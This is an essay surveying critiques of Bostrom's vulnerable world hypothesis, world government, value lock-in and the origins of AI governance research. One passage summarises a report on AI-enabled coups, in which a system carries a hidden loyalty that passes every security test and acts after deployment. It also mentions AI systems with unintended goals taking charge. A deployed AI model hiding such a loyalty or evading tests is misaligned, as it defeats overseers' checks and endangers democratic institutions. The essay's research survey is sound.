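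Nielsen suspected that people's answers depend on their training, because physicists and chemists have a sense of how much in nature may remain undiscovered and economists mostly don't. Hanson doesn't fit this theory neatly, since he is an economist with a master's degree in physics.

Artificial intelligence has made the question more pressing. Developers now run "uplift" studies, which test whether people with access to a model get further with a dangerous task than people without it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain biological or chemical weapons. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution over biology with its ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice that much. In August Anthropic reported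 that one criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money, work that would once have needed a team.

This evidence measures help with tasks rather than harm done, so it is not the series Hanson asked for. It does show how a trend towards deadlier small groups could begin, with a fall in the skill an attacker needs. His objection is a good reason to doubt that small groups are already far deadlier than they used to be, but a much weaker reason to expect that they never will be.

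### Only half of the ledger

Bostrom had left out most of the drawbacks of stronger governance, partly because they were well known. Hanson also objected to this, replying that scholars had written a great deal about the advantages too. He argued that if it was worth searching the far future for unnoticed benefits, it was equally worth searching for unnoticed harms, such as his own suggestion that a world government might destroy itself.

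Bostrom's defenders can say that he acknowledged leaving out well-known dangers and claimed only a pro tanto reason. That would be enough if he hadn't ended with advice to people in power. A well-known danger can also be much worse in a new setting. For example, people know that governments abuse police files but have no experience of a government that films every home on Earth.

Hanson also worried that "bad cases make bad law". Lawyers use this maxim when a judge bends a rule to help one sympathetic plaintiff and leaves a worse rule for everyone else. It applies less well to policies against extinction, because the extreme case may account for most of what is at stake. But the powers would also exist in ordinary years. If a black ball turned up once a century, the freedom tags would still monitor people with no connection to one during the other 99 years.

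### Tabarrok's antidotes

Maxwell Tabarrok entered his essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* in a 2022 contest for criticisms of effective altruism. It defends political liberty and fast technological progress even if the urn contains black balls. His main idea was that some balls protect against others. Strict surveillance of laboratories might stop bioterrorism, but so might cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems.

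Tabarrok assumed that every black ball has at least one antidote, and that a civilisation with every possible technology would be safe. On these assumptions, the danger comes only from drawing a black ball before its antidote. He argued that drawing many balls at once reduces this danger, because a black ball and its antidote may come out together.

This is true, but the effect is small. If an urn holds *N* balls and people draw *m* at a time, the chance that a particular antidote arrives before its black ball or together with it is

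½ + ½ × (*m* − 1) / (*N* − 1).

The table uses an urn of 100 balls. The last column covers the case where ten of them are black, each black ball has a different antidote, and drawing a black ball without its antidote is immediately fatal.

| Balls drawn at a time | One black ball: chance of safety | Ten black balls: chance of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 55% | about 0.2% |
| 50 | 75% | about 5% |

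So broad progress doesn't protect anyone in this model unless people can empty a large part of the urn at once. Tabarrok's case for speed is better. If a black ball takes time to do its damage, people may find an antidote first, and faster research shortens the period of risk. Suppose the risk of disaster is 10% a year and the antidote takes ten years to find. Civilisation then has a 35% chance of surviving until it is found. If research goes twice as fast, the antidote takes five years and the chance rises to 59%.

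One of his readers pointed out that discovering an antidote doesn't protect anybody until people have made and distributed it. If making and distributing it takes five years however fast the researchers work, doubling their speed shortens the period of vulnerability only from fifteen years to ten, and raises the chance of survival from 21% to 35%. A defence may have to work everywhere and all the time against an attacker who may need to use a weapon only once, in one place. The reader asked whether people would feel safe if everyone on Earth learned every possible technology tomorrow.

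Tabarrok answered that price matters. Against a virus that cost an attacker $5 per infection, a vaccine might have to cost $1 a dose, and he would count something as an antidote only if it was cheap and powerful enough to work when it and the black ball appeared together. This defends the claim about drawing them together by making it true by definition. It also makes it much less obvious that every black ball has an antidote. He had inferred that from how rare black balls must be, given roughly 500 million harmless inventions and ideas so far. But most of those have nothing to do with any particular danger, and unrelated inventions wouldn't stop a virus, however many there were.

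Tabarrok acknowledged that humanity's survival so far offers little reassurance. He calculated that this record would be more likely than not if each batch of 100,000 inventions had a 99.993% chance of being safe. At that level of safety, if people were making three billion inventions a year by 2200, they would have only about a 12% chance of surviving that year. He meant this as a limit on the risk, not a forecast, but the limit is loose enough that Bostrom could still be right.

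### A state that has to stay in power

In the second half of his essay, Tabarrok argued that Bostrom's remedy could increase the total risk, so even someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe might have reason to reject it. This argument doesn't depend on Bostrom's urn metaphor.

States have come closer than anyone else to killing 15% of the world's people. Tabarrok estimated that the Mongol conquests killed perhaps more than 10%, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodians. He argued that a world government would have to hold on to power before it could prevent anything, so it would have reasons to crush dissent, find scapegoats and suppress harmless inventions that might create powerful new groups, as trade and industry once did at the expense of Europe's landowners. It would also need nuclear weapons and an AI that watched everyone, which he considered the two most dangerous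 technologies of the time. He expected it to keep searching the urn for black balls, because those inventions help a ruler stay in power.

This last step is doubtful because governments mostly build terrible weapons out of fear of other governments, and one without rivals would have less reason to build them. Tabarrok anticipated this objection, pointing out that some of the deadliest wars have been civil wars. That's a fair point, but a state that can already watch all its rebels doesn't obviously need a plague to defeat them.

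He was more convincing on whether a world government would use its power well. Most governments could already tax pollution within their own borders without other countries' agreement, but many subsidise fossil fuels and wasteful farming instead, because the people who benefit are better organised than the people who pay. A bigger state wouldn't fix this and might make it worse, since a world government could spread the cost of each favour over billions more people.

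Readers also accused Tabarrok of misreading Bostrom. He had written that, on Bostrom's view, even a small credence in the hypothesis might require watching and controlling everyone on Earth. Bostrom's remark that it would be unacceptable for a single state to refuse was only about an imagined biological technique that could kill billions. Tabarrok conceded that he had been a little sloppy, but pointed to the box on policy at the top of the paper. He also denied that the claim held even in that case, because good enough vaccines would work too. His critic replied that this changes the example, because the technique isn't a black ball if vaccines can stop the disease in time.

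The readers were right about the text, and the mistake makes Bostrom look more reckless than he was, but it barely weakens the argument about how states behave. Bostrom and Tabarrok also disagreed less about practice than the essay suggests. Tabarrok allowed that modest international policing of the most dangerous technologies could pick "low-hanging fruit", and said agreement and monitoring had helped with nuclear weapons. A commenter on *the technology of liberalism*, a LessWrong post that criticised Bostrom for leaning towards centralisation, went further, saying that a limited and fairly competent form of world government had in fact followed the atomic bomb.

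### Where would-be destroyers come from

Bostrom treated the apocalyptic residual as a roughly fixed part of any large population. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković asked what makes a person join it. Ćirković, who had edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom, presented his reply as an addition to Bostrom's paper rather than an attack on it.

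Ćirković proposed that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of real would-be destroyers of civilisation, much as it does Ye Wenjie in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, she sees Red Guards beat her father to death. Years later, having come to despise humanity, she invites an alien civilisation to invade. If Ćirković is right, surveillance that slowly turned into tyranny would create more of the people it was meant to catch, and governments would respond with more surveillance.

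A novel is weak evidence, and even in this one Ye's chief ally is an American billionaire whose radical environmentalism has turned him against humanity. The evidence from real cases is mixed. Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, left an Egyptian prison more extreme than when he entered, and many accounts attribute the change to the torture he suffered there. But Aum Shinrikyo developed in democratic Japan.

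Even if surveillance creates more would-be attackers, it could still reduce the number who succeed. Suppose it doubles their number from 8,000 to 16,000. Stopping 99% of them would leave 160, far fewer than the original 8,000, but stopping only 40% would leave 9,600. A system that doubles the number of attackers has to stop half of them to break even. Ćirković's argument is therefore strongest against incomplete or badly run surveillance, which governments would have for years before they had anything better.

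Ćirković also proposed that researchers map how technologies depend on one another, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that people could see the dangerous branches early and avoid them. Bostrom, by contrast, mostly treated invention as a random draw from an urn. Ćirković compared the problem to fixing a car, which looks hopeless to the owner but is routine for a mechanic who knows how the parts fit together.

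Mechanics can learn from the many cars that have already broken down, but nobody has that experience with technologies that don't exist. A good map of black balls would also be dangerous, because it could help people develop the same technologies that careful governments would use it to avoid. Nielsen noted that just naming a terrible technology can help bring it about, and thought early warnings about AI had inspired several of the people who later founded the leading AI companies. Still, even a rough and partly secret map could show which few fields need close supervision, and that would weaken the case for supervising everybody.

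### Defence without a centre

Whether an invention is a black ball depends partly on what surrounds it. Nielsen gave the example of fire, which is much less of a threat where people have fire engines and flame-resistant materials. Similarly, a germ that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune. People could therefore make a vulnerable world safer by changing the surroundings, without surveillance.

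Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has built a programme on this idea and calls it "d/acc", for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He set it out in a November 2023 essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. The programme is close to Bostrom's differential technological development, but adds the condition that the protective technologies shouldn't give more power to a central authority.

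In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin quoted Bostrom's description of the freedom tag and objected that "the center is often itself the source of risk". His example was Covid. Research that governments had funded may have started the pandemic, he wrote, and the World Health Organization took years to accept that the virus was airborne. (Scientists still dispute the first point.)

He imagined a pandemic in 2042 that goes differently. Most buildings filter their air. People carry testers that beep when the virus is present. About 60% of them put on masks when their tester beeps and stay home if they are infected. Nobody forces them to, and the disease dies out in two months.

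Whether this would work depends on how contagious the disease is. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each infected person would normally infect three others, the filters halve that, and the 60% who follow the advice infect nobody. Each case then leads to 0.6 new ones, and the outbreak shrinks. But for a disease like measles, where one person can infect 15, the same measures leave three new cases for every old one. Buterin's defences would handle many outbreaks, including some deliberate ones, but an attacker who could choose the disease would look for one the defences couldn't stop.

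Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin "dominant" if it is extremely difficult to defend against, no matter what other technology people have. One example would be a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth, which he thought implausible. He took self-replicating machines more seriously, and saw little protection against them except to stop anyone from developing them. Buterin's programme could be enough only if there are no dominant recipes and somebody pays for it. Nielsen complained in 2023 that neither Bostrom nor Buterin had solved the funding problem. Buterin has since proposed ways of paying for projects that benefit everyone. In one of them, human jurors judge a small sample of cases and competing AI models fill in the rest, though he expects that people will need to improve on it.

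Buterin also accepted much of Bostrom's conditional claim. He wrote that where attack is easier than defence, there is a constant risk either of catastrophe or of someone posing as a protector and staying in power permanently. The criticism of his earlier essay that he found most compelling was that superintelligent AI might arrive within years, before defences are ready.

For that case he suggested making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If he became convinced that something stronger was necessary, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless all three of a set of international bodies signed a permission every week. The permission would cover every machine or none, so no government could exempt its own army.

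This proposal is much less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera, and it would not affect ordinary laptops. But it would still create a limited form of the global authority that Buterin distrusts, and it resembles the nanofactories that Phoenix and Treder wanted to connect to a central controller. Any one of the three bodies could stop the world's AI industry. If each had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing to sign in a given year, there would be a 14% chance that at least one of them did. Buterin regarded both liability and the pause as temporary measures, because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

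Nielsen took the hypothesis more seriously than most of its critics, and he was one of the few to ask whether surveillance could be designed to protect liberty. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, so he was surprised at how little harm Apple, Google and the National Security Agency seemed to have done to individuals. He wanted to know why, and whether designers could produce "provably beneficial surveillance", which would catch catastrophic threats while giving very strong guarantees that people's freedoms would be protected. He thought there were obvious improvements to try, because past systems had worked with little outside oversight or competition.

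Part of the answer to his question is surely that Apple has competitors and can't arrest anyone, and that courts and newspapers can embarrass it. A worldwide surveillance system would have no competitors, and it might lack the other checks too. Nielsen didn't recommend such a system. He suspected there were other solutions, although he wasn't yet sure which was most promising.

### Who gets to choose

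Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2024) questioned who should be deciding these things, arguing in *Democratising Risk* that a small and unrepresentative group had shaped the study of existential risk around its own values. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as an existential catastrophe. That rules out the obvious response to dangerous inventions, which is to stop making them, and leaves a choice between surveillance and disaster. Cremer and Kemp thought people who don't share his hopes for a high-tech future would see more options. Their example was weather weapons, on which research seems to have dwindled after a treaty in the 1970s.

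Bostrom had favoured giving up some lines of research, so the objection is weaker than his critics made it. But his case against stopping research more widely rests partly on what he thinks the future is for, and someone who would be content with today's technology has much less to lose by slowing down.

Cremer and Kemp's main worry was "response risk", the danger that a remedy does more harm than the threat. They described a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use a crisis to take powers that they don't give back. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and the threat of nuclear war led it to give the president sole power to launch its missiles. They cited a study that found more deaths from natural disasters where governments had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the disasters' severity. They also saw little or no evidence that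 mass surveillance had prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. The organisations most likely to build a black ball, which they called "Agents of Doom", are often the armies, powerful states and huge technology companies that would run the surveillance.

Bostrom's freedom tag would watch individuals, but a military laboratory would probably have an exemption, which is a serious problem for his scheme. The evidence from American counterterrorism surveillance is a weaker objection, because the agencies mostly collected phone and internet records, and nobody has tried anything as intrusive as the Panopticon. Such a system might work better than those programs, though it would certainly be harder to switch off.

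They wanted citizens' assemblies to debate such policies and the wider public to approve them. They expected this to make decisions better and fairer, and relied on a theoretical result that a diverse group of problem-solvers can beat a group of individually better ones. The result assumes that everyone has the same goal and can recognise a better answer. Neither assumption is likely to hold here, because people disagree about what kind of future to aim for and nobody can test an answer by allowing a global catastrophe.

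Elections don't reliably protect against the Stomp Reflex either. The US Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1. Cremer and Kemp could reply that they have in mind slow deliberation, not frightened legislators acting in a hurry. They would be right, and this is a good reason to hold the debate before an emergency. Bostrom also wanted early debate, but mainly so that governments would be ready to act, and an assembly might decide that they shouldn't be ready.

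### Hypothesis or remedy

Few of these objections make the vulnerable world hypothesis less likely. A critic would have to show that a world with patchy policing and no global authority would probably survive whatever people invent. Buterin's defences and Tabarrok's antidotes could show this if protection generally arrives in time and dominant recipes for ruin don't exist, but nobody knows whether either condition holds. The missing trend Hanson points to makes it less likely that the danger is close, but it is much weaker evidence against the hypothesis, which sets no deadline. Nobody has drawn Ćirković's map, though it would count heavily against the hypothesis if it showed no black balls.

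The remaining arguments are objections to Bostrom's remedy. A surveillance state might massacre its subjects, create its own enemies or exempt the laboratories that matter most. Other complaints are that Bostrom left out the harms and that nobody asked the public. Someone could accept all of these objections and still think the hypothesis is true, because an easy way to destroy cities could exist even if the remedy is a bad one. The world would then be in more trouble than Bostrom supposed, since his remedy would be unsafe too.

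## Oxford philosophers divided on centralization and lock-in

Some of Bostrom's colleagues at Oxford had worried about that remedy well before he published it. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, posted *Singleton: the risks and benefits of one world governments* on LessWrong. He thought a world government would reduce most of the large existential risks. Nuclear war would become less likely, countries would fight pandemics with one plan, and regulating synthetic biology and AI might become possible. But he also thought a stable world tyranny with modern surveillance would itself be an existential catastrophe. The case for world government therefore depended, in his view, on how likely it was to become a tyranny, which he admitted he didn't know.

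### Armstrong's research plan

Most of the post is a plan for finding out. Armstrong would consider a world government acceptable if it was at least as good as a developed democracy today. He chose this modest standard because people with very different politics could agree on it, and because people who long for a particular utopia are poor judges of whether it would work. He also expected a democratic world government to last only until AI or some other technology changed everything.

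He looked at how governments had changed from within, setting aside popular revolutions because a surveillance state could probably prevent them. His impression was that dictatorships aren't very stable, and that regimes are most likely to get worse just after a violent change and unlikely to get much worse after the first few generations of leaders. He called this picture very informal, but it surprised him because he had never considered that surveillance dictatorships might not last.

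But nearly all of these governments had neighbours. Armstrong wondered whether Britain would have become more democratic in the nineteenth century without revolutionary France, and whether communism in eastern Europe would have collapsed if so many people hadn't left. He suggested studying isolated societies such as Tokugawa Japan, but knew of no good example of a large, isolated and recent democracy.

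Armstrong's advice on safeguards is more useful. He concluded that arguments about openness, federalism or gun ownership were mostly a distraction until somebody had rough figures for both the risk of tyranny and the reduction in other existential risks. Suppose a world government would cut other existential risks by 5 percentage points, and that permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction. If an open government had a 3% chance of becoming a tyranny and a secretive one had an 8% chance, only the open one would be worth creating. At 3% and 4%, either would be worth creating, and at 6% and 8%, neither would. One reader objected, rightly I think, that cutting the chance of permanent tyranny from 4% to 3% matters a great deal even if it doesn't change the decision.

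Other readers doubted that a world government would solve much, because wars between states might become civil wars. Someone answered that many countries look after their own forests well, while fleets from many countries have badly overfished the seas. But another reader pointed out that a government can divide a forest into plots and hold one company responsible for each, so the difference may have less to do with the lack of a world government than with trees staying in place.

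Armstrong was more willing than most to consider surveillance. In *Surrendering to big brother might be the least bad option*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, he suggested that governments might soon be able to eradicate blue-collar crime. The methods he listed included drugs, targeted lobotomies and large-scale social manipulation, all of which seem more extreme than cameras.

### Ord's order of events

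Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defined an unrecoverable dystopia as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". He distinguished three ways this could happen. Rulers might force a dystopia on everyone, most people might choose one because they believed in a bad ideology, or competition might produce one that nobody wanted. A world authority could prevent the third kind, as Bostrom had argued about evolution, but it would make the other two easier to establish and harder to escape.

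Ord saw strong reasons for countries to cooperate. He told Andy Fitch in an interview about the book that if people could rule out war between great powers, perhaps a tenth of the coming century's existential risk would disappear. But he also warned that institutions designed never to fail even once might overreach and reduce humanity's potential without anyone noticing. He was wary of world government. He wanted enough coordination to stop any nation from gambling with everyone's future, but thought that turning the world into something like one big country would probably increase the total risk, because it could lead to permanent totalitarianism.

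His plan for humanity has three stages. People should first reach "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low. In the second stage, the "long reflection", they should work out what sort of future would be best before they do anything irreversible. Only then should they start to create that future.

The order follows from Ord's estimates. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* gives his figure for existential risk this century as 1 in 6. If every century were that dangerous, the chance of surviving ten centuries of reflection would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, it would be 99%. On Ord's figures, a delay of a thousand years would lose only 0.00002% of the reachable galaxies, because the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of them out of reach each year.

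During those thousand years, though, somebody would have to stop every group on Earth from building a weapon that could kill everyone or settling other stars on its own terms. Ord told Fitch that this would take new institutions, but that it was not yet clear which would help most. His most specific suggestion was to appoint representatives for future generations, perhaps with seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords. They might improve the laws, but they would do little to stop a group from building such a weapon or settling other stars.

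### MacAskill's paradox

MacAskill's main political worry in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) was "value lock-in", which he defined as an event that makes one value system, or one set of them, "persist for an extremely long time" (quoted in Reason's review, *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*). The reviewer's examples are the founding of a world government and an AI that comes to dominate the world while following fixed rules.

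MacAskill didn't want to lock in the values of today's liberal democracies either. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if the Nazis had won, people would now be congratulating themselves on their moral progress. He thought modern societies were probably still far from the moral truth and should keep looking for it, so he favoured free speech, cultural diversity and political experiments, including charter cities (new cities with their own laws). Quillette's *The Problem with Longtermism* (2022) describes such projects as "extremely quixotic and almost certainly counterproductive".

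A world of many experiments may not last, because the society with the strongest army or the fastest-growing population could absorb the others even if it is no better than they are. MacAskill suggested international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market. He called this the "lock-in paradox", meaning that people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a much more thorough lock-in of values.

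Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, agreed with much of MacAskill's book but thought he had overlooked the danger in his own proposals. A central power that could hold back change for centuries, or limit competition between nations, might cause the lock-in MacAskill feared. Hanson expected values to converge much faster under such a power than under competition. The objection is serious because a limit on population would have to bind India and China, each with about 1.4 billion people and nuclear weapons, and an authority that could do that could enforce many other rules.

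In a passage quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill wrote that locking in open-minded values was better than locking in narrow ones, but that removing the risk of lock-in altogether was better still. *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a philosopher's review, notes that later generations may regret the open society he wanted to leave them, though the reviewer still considers it the most prudent way to respect their autonomy.

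### How AI could make lock-in last

Hanson also doubted that anyone could freeze values. Cities and companies can outlive their founders by centuries, but their values change, and old software stops working properly. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had relied on lock-in to argue that this century might be the most important in history. He conceded in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy".

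Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argued in much more detail in *AGI and Lock-in* that a dominant institution with artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They assumed that AGI would be developed, and defined it as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argued that such lock-in was feasible but didn't say it was likely.

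The institution would first have to preserve a record of its goal. A written constitution is a poor record, since nobody can ask its writers about cases they never imagined. An AGI that had studied the founders closely could answer such questions, and so could a digital copy of a founder's brain. Copying errors needn't build up. If each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of damage in a year, and the institution keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of losing that digit falls to 0.03%. With eleven copies it's less than one in a billion, and engineers have more efficient methods.

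The institution would also need enforcers who stayed loyal. Shulman had earlier suggested staffing the police and army with copies of one carefully tested mind, and replacing each copy before its views could change. The three authors added that the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system for each important decision, or brief many copies separately and take a vote. A very cautious institution could ban the kinds of philosophy that might change its mind, or stop technological progress. That partly answers Hanson, because much software fails when the hardware and programs around it change, and an institution that accepted stagnation could prevent many of those changes.

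Finally, AI systems don't have to age or retire, so the institution would avoid the succession crises that Caplan described. Medicine might also keep a dictator alive, but Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Dictators usually lose power in other ways, so a loyal army would probably do more to preserve a regime than extending the dictator's life.

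They also considered the cost of assigning an AI to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, or $87,600 a year, over 600 times the $140 that Bostrom had in mind for his freedom tags. But they noted that the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the annual cost would reach $140 in 11 to 36 years.

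Finnveden and colleagues were most confident that goals could be stored and rivals suppressed, and less sure that AI would stay loyal. Their argument assumes that somebody learns to control AI's goals. If nobody does, they expected AI systems with other goals to end up in charge, which would not resolve the concern about lock-in.

Lock-in needn't involve a central authority. According to *What is lock-in?*, Riedel had earlier defined it as a singleton run by AGI with stable values. The 2023 definition is wider, covering any event after which far fewer futures remain likely. It would include many independent groups sending colonists in different directions, if that made global coordination permanently impossible, as it might. So delaying the creation of a central authority doesn't necessarily keep options open.

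### Who might seize power

80,000 Hours put the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what they called a highly simplified calculation. They shared Caplan's worry that a global institution set up to prevent catastrophes might become totalitarian.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report that Forethought published in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how a very small group might seize power, even in an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. The leaders of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a system that would pass every security test and act on that loyalty only after an army had deployed it. Or a few insiders could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack their way to power.

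Would-be dictators have always needed other people's help. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers to obey an illegal order, and each has a 95% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all obey is under 1%. A hundred copies of the same AI would probably all make the same decision, so the chance that all obey could be close to 95%. Davidson and his co-authors wanted developers to check their systems for hidden loyalties and share the best ones with several institutions. They also wanted governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier.

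In Forethought's 2025 essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill gave another reason to fear concentrated power. He argued that a future could avoid obvious disasters and still be far worse than it might have been, because its value may be the product of several factors. A society that gets 70% of the way to the ideal on each of five factors would achieve only about 17% of the possible value (0.7⁵). Locking in a decent but unreflective society could therefore lose most of the future's possible value.

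He hoped that people who care about doing good might achieve much of it by trading with people who want other things. This is far more promising if many people have something to trade. If each ruler has a 10% chance of caring about the best possible future, a single ruler probably won't care, but there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent rulers will. That ruler might buy distant galaxies cheaply from neighbours who have no use for them.

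### A world government by accident

By 2026 MacAskill was also asking how to design a world government, in case one formed unplanned. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), he and Hadshar argued that the first project to build AGI might become a world government. Its board would decide what the AI should obey. If AI then improved fast enough, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, and the board would decide whether to give any power back.

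If that is a real possibility, they wrote, several arrangements become more attractive:

- Governments should lead the project, because company boards have no experience of controlling political power and might answer to one chief executive.
- Several democracies should share control, so that the others can resist if one of them turns authoritarian.
- Each country should have a fixed share of the votes. Otherwise a country that could create digital citizens, or raise children with robots, might take over by growing fastest.
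- The arrangement should expire after a set number of years, when the members would negotiate a new one with help from much better AI.
- Countries outside the project should get large benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty, so that they have less reason to attack it.

MacAskill and Hadshar preferred a project run by democracies to one run by the whole world, partly because the United States would never agree to a global project. They cited a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. They also argued that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters widens representation by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only one more.

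That last argument treats the voters as a random sample of humanity. A hundred million people from allied rich countries have a lot in common, so the other 7.9 billion would add more new opinions than the logarithm implies. The argument for starting with the countries that might agree is stronger.

MacAskill and Hadshar held these views weakly and asked only what this one scenario would favour. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill tentatively called such a project the best feasible option but worried that it might concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would.

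Bostrom, who had left Oxford by then, sided more with the companies, which is striking because he had coined the term "singleton". In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a 2025 working paper, he proposed that one or more corporations develop AGI under government rules, while people and countries worldwide bought shares. He admitted that the model was very imperfect, but thought it fairer and more practical than a new Manhattan Project or an international laboratory, especially if AGI was coming soon. The model shares a weakness with the windfall clause, since shareholders' rights depend on how well courts enforce them. Shares also go to people with money, so most of humanity would own very little unless somebody bought shares for them.

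He also took a different view of delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 working paper in which he considered only the interests of people alive today. A thousand-year delay would barely reduce the number of galaxies humanity can reach, but everyone alive now would die long before it ended unless medicine improved enormously. He compared building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Under many assumptions, he favoured reaching AGI quickly and pausing briefly before fully deploying it, though he warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

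| | Is a single authority needed? | When? | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong | It would help, if tyranny is unlikely enough | Before advanced AI | Perhaps, since many dictatorships have softened from within |
| Ord | Binding coordination, but not one world state | Before the long reflection | It should leave as many futures open as possible |
| MacAskill | Perhaps not, but one may form anyway | When a project builds AGI | Yes, if its mandate expires |
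| Finnveden and colleagues | They take no position | Any time after AGI | Only in ways that its designers allow |
| Bostrom, in 2025 | Not for developing AGI | Companies can start now | Yes, while governments can still control the companies |

### Coordinate first, stay open afterwards

Ord and MacAskill both wanted humanity to become safe and then keep its options open. But a body strong enough to stop every rival can also stop its own replacement, which may look much like a rival to the people running it.

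MacAskill and Hadshar took the idea of an expiry date from Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Under its interim agreement of 1964, an American company held more than 60% of the votes. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped every member at 40%. The dominant member therefore gave up control, but European governments could threaten to build their own satellites and rockets, and the Americans wanted them in the network. The junior partners in an AGI project that already dominated the world would have much less to bargain with.

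The United Nations is a less encouraging precedent. Its charter required the General Assembly to consider, by its tenth annual session, a conference to review the whole charter. In 1955 the Assembly agreed to hold one at an appropriate time, but it still hasn't done so. Even if it did, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block the resulting changes.

An expiry date would be more effective if the authority physically lost its power on that date, much as Buterin's proposed AI chips would stop working without a weekly signature. This would work only as long as the authority couldn't make its own chips or disable the signature requirement.

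Finnveden and his co-authors suggested building an institution that resists all sources of change except a few its founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The AI systems that enforced a ban on dangerous weapons would also enforce election results and remove any official who refused to leave. I think this makes the idea coherent. People often replace a government without abolishing the state, and a world authority could in principle work the same way.

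If voters could dissolve the authority and go back to competing states, though, the arms races would return. The founders would therefore have to lock in the ban, the voting rules and a decision about who can vote, including whether digital minds can. A mistake in any of these could last as long as the protections.

The safeguards would also have to be extremely reliable. Suppose the long reflection lasts a thousand years and people review the authority every ten. If the authority has a 99% chance of stepping down if asked at each review, the chance that it would do so at all 100 is only 37%. Raising that overall chance to 99% would require a 99.99% chance at each review. A single failure could be permanent, because an authority that refused to leave could cancel the remaining reviews.

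Some countries could instead keep enough military strength to overthrow the authority if it turns bad. That could work where defences are good and the world can survive a few violations. But if one violation could kill everyone, a country strong enough to remove the authority would also be strong enough to cause the disaster. The authority would have to disarm everyone, and people would have to rely on rules that nobody had tested on an institution with no rivals.

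## From singleton theory to AI governance research at the Future of Humanity Institute

Nobody can test a world authority before creating one, but from about 2013 researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute began to split the problem into smaller questions they could model, put to the public or hand to engineers. They asked how much danger a race to build AI adds, whether voters would accept rules on AI, and how one country could check what another does with its computers. Much of the field now called AI governance grew out of this work.

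### A three-year project

Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 with a grant from the technology writer James Martin. The grant was enough to pay a few people for three years, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. In the early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and they sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills, according to Sandberg's (2024) insider account, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Their first large project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement.

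AI gradually became the institute's main focus. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*. The book's success brought the institute far more money. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the donation behind the second grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Just before the pandemic the institute had about 40 staff.

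By then its researchers had concluded that solving the technical problem of AI safety might not be enough, because companies and governments would still have to use the solution. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, joined in 2017 to set up a programme on the governance of AI. It became the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2018 and grew into the institute's largest team. (GovAI, as the centre calls itself, also counts a group at Yale from 2016 among its forerunners.)

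The centre left Oxford in 2021. Sandberg says it wanted to escape the philosophy faculty's restrictions. The immediate cause was that DeepMind, Google's AI company, had offered Dafoe a senior job, and the university wouldn't let him hold both posts. Dafoe stayed on as a co-leader of the new non-profit, so one of its leaders worked for an AI company while it studied how to regulate such companies. It addressed this potential conflict of interest partly by refusing money from private companies. Ben Garfinkel now runs it. In 2025 it took its largest group of year-long visitors so far and tried out a London office. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes plans for a bigger presence in Washington.

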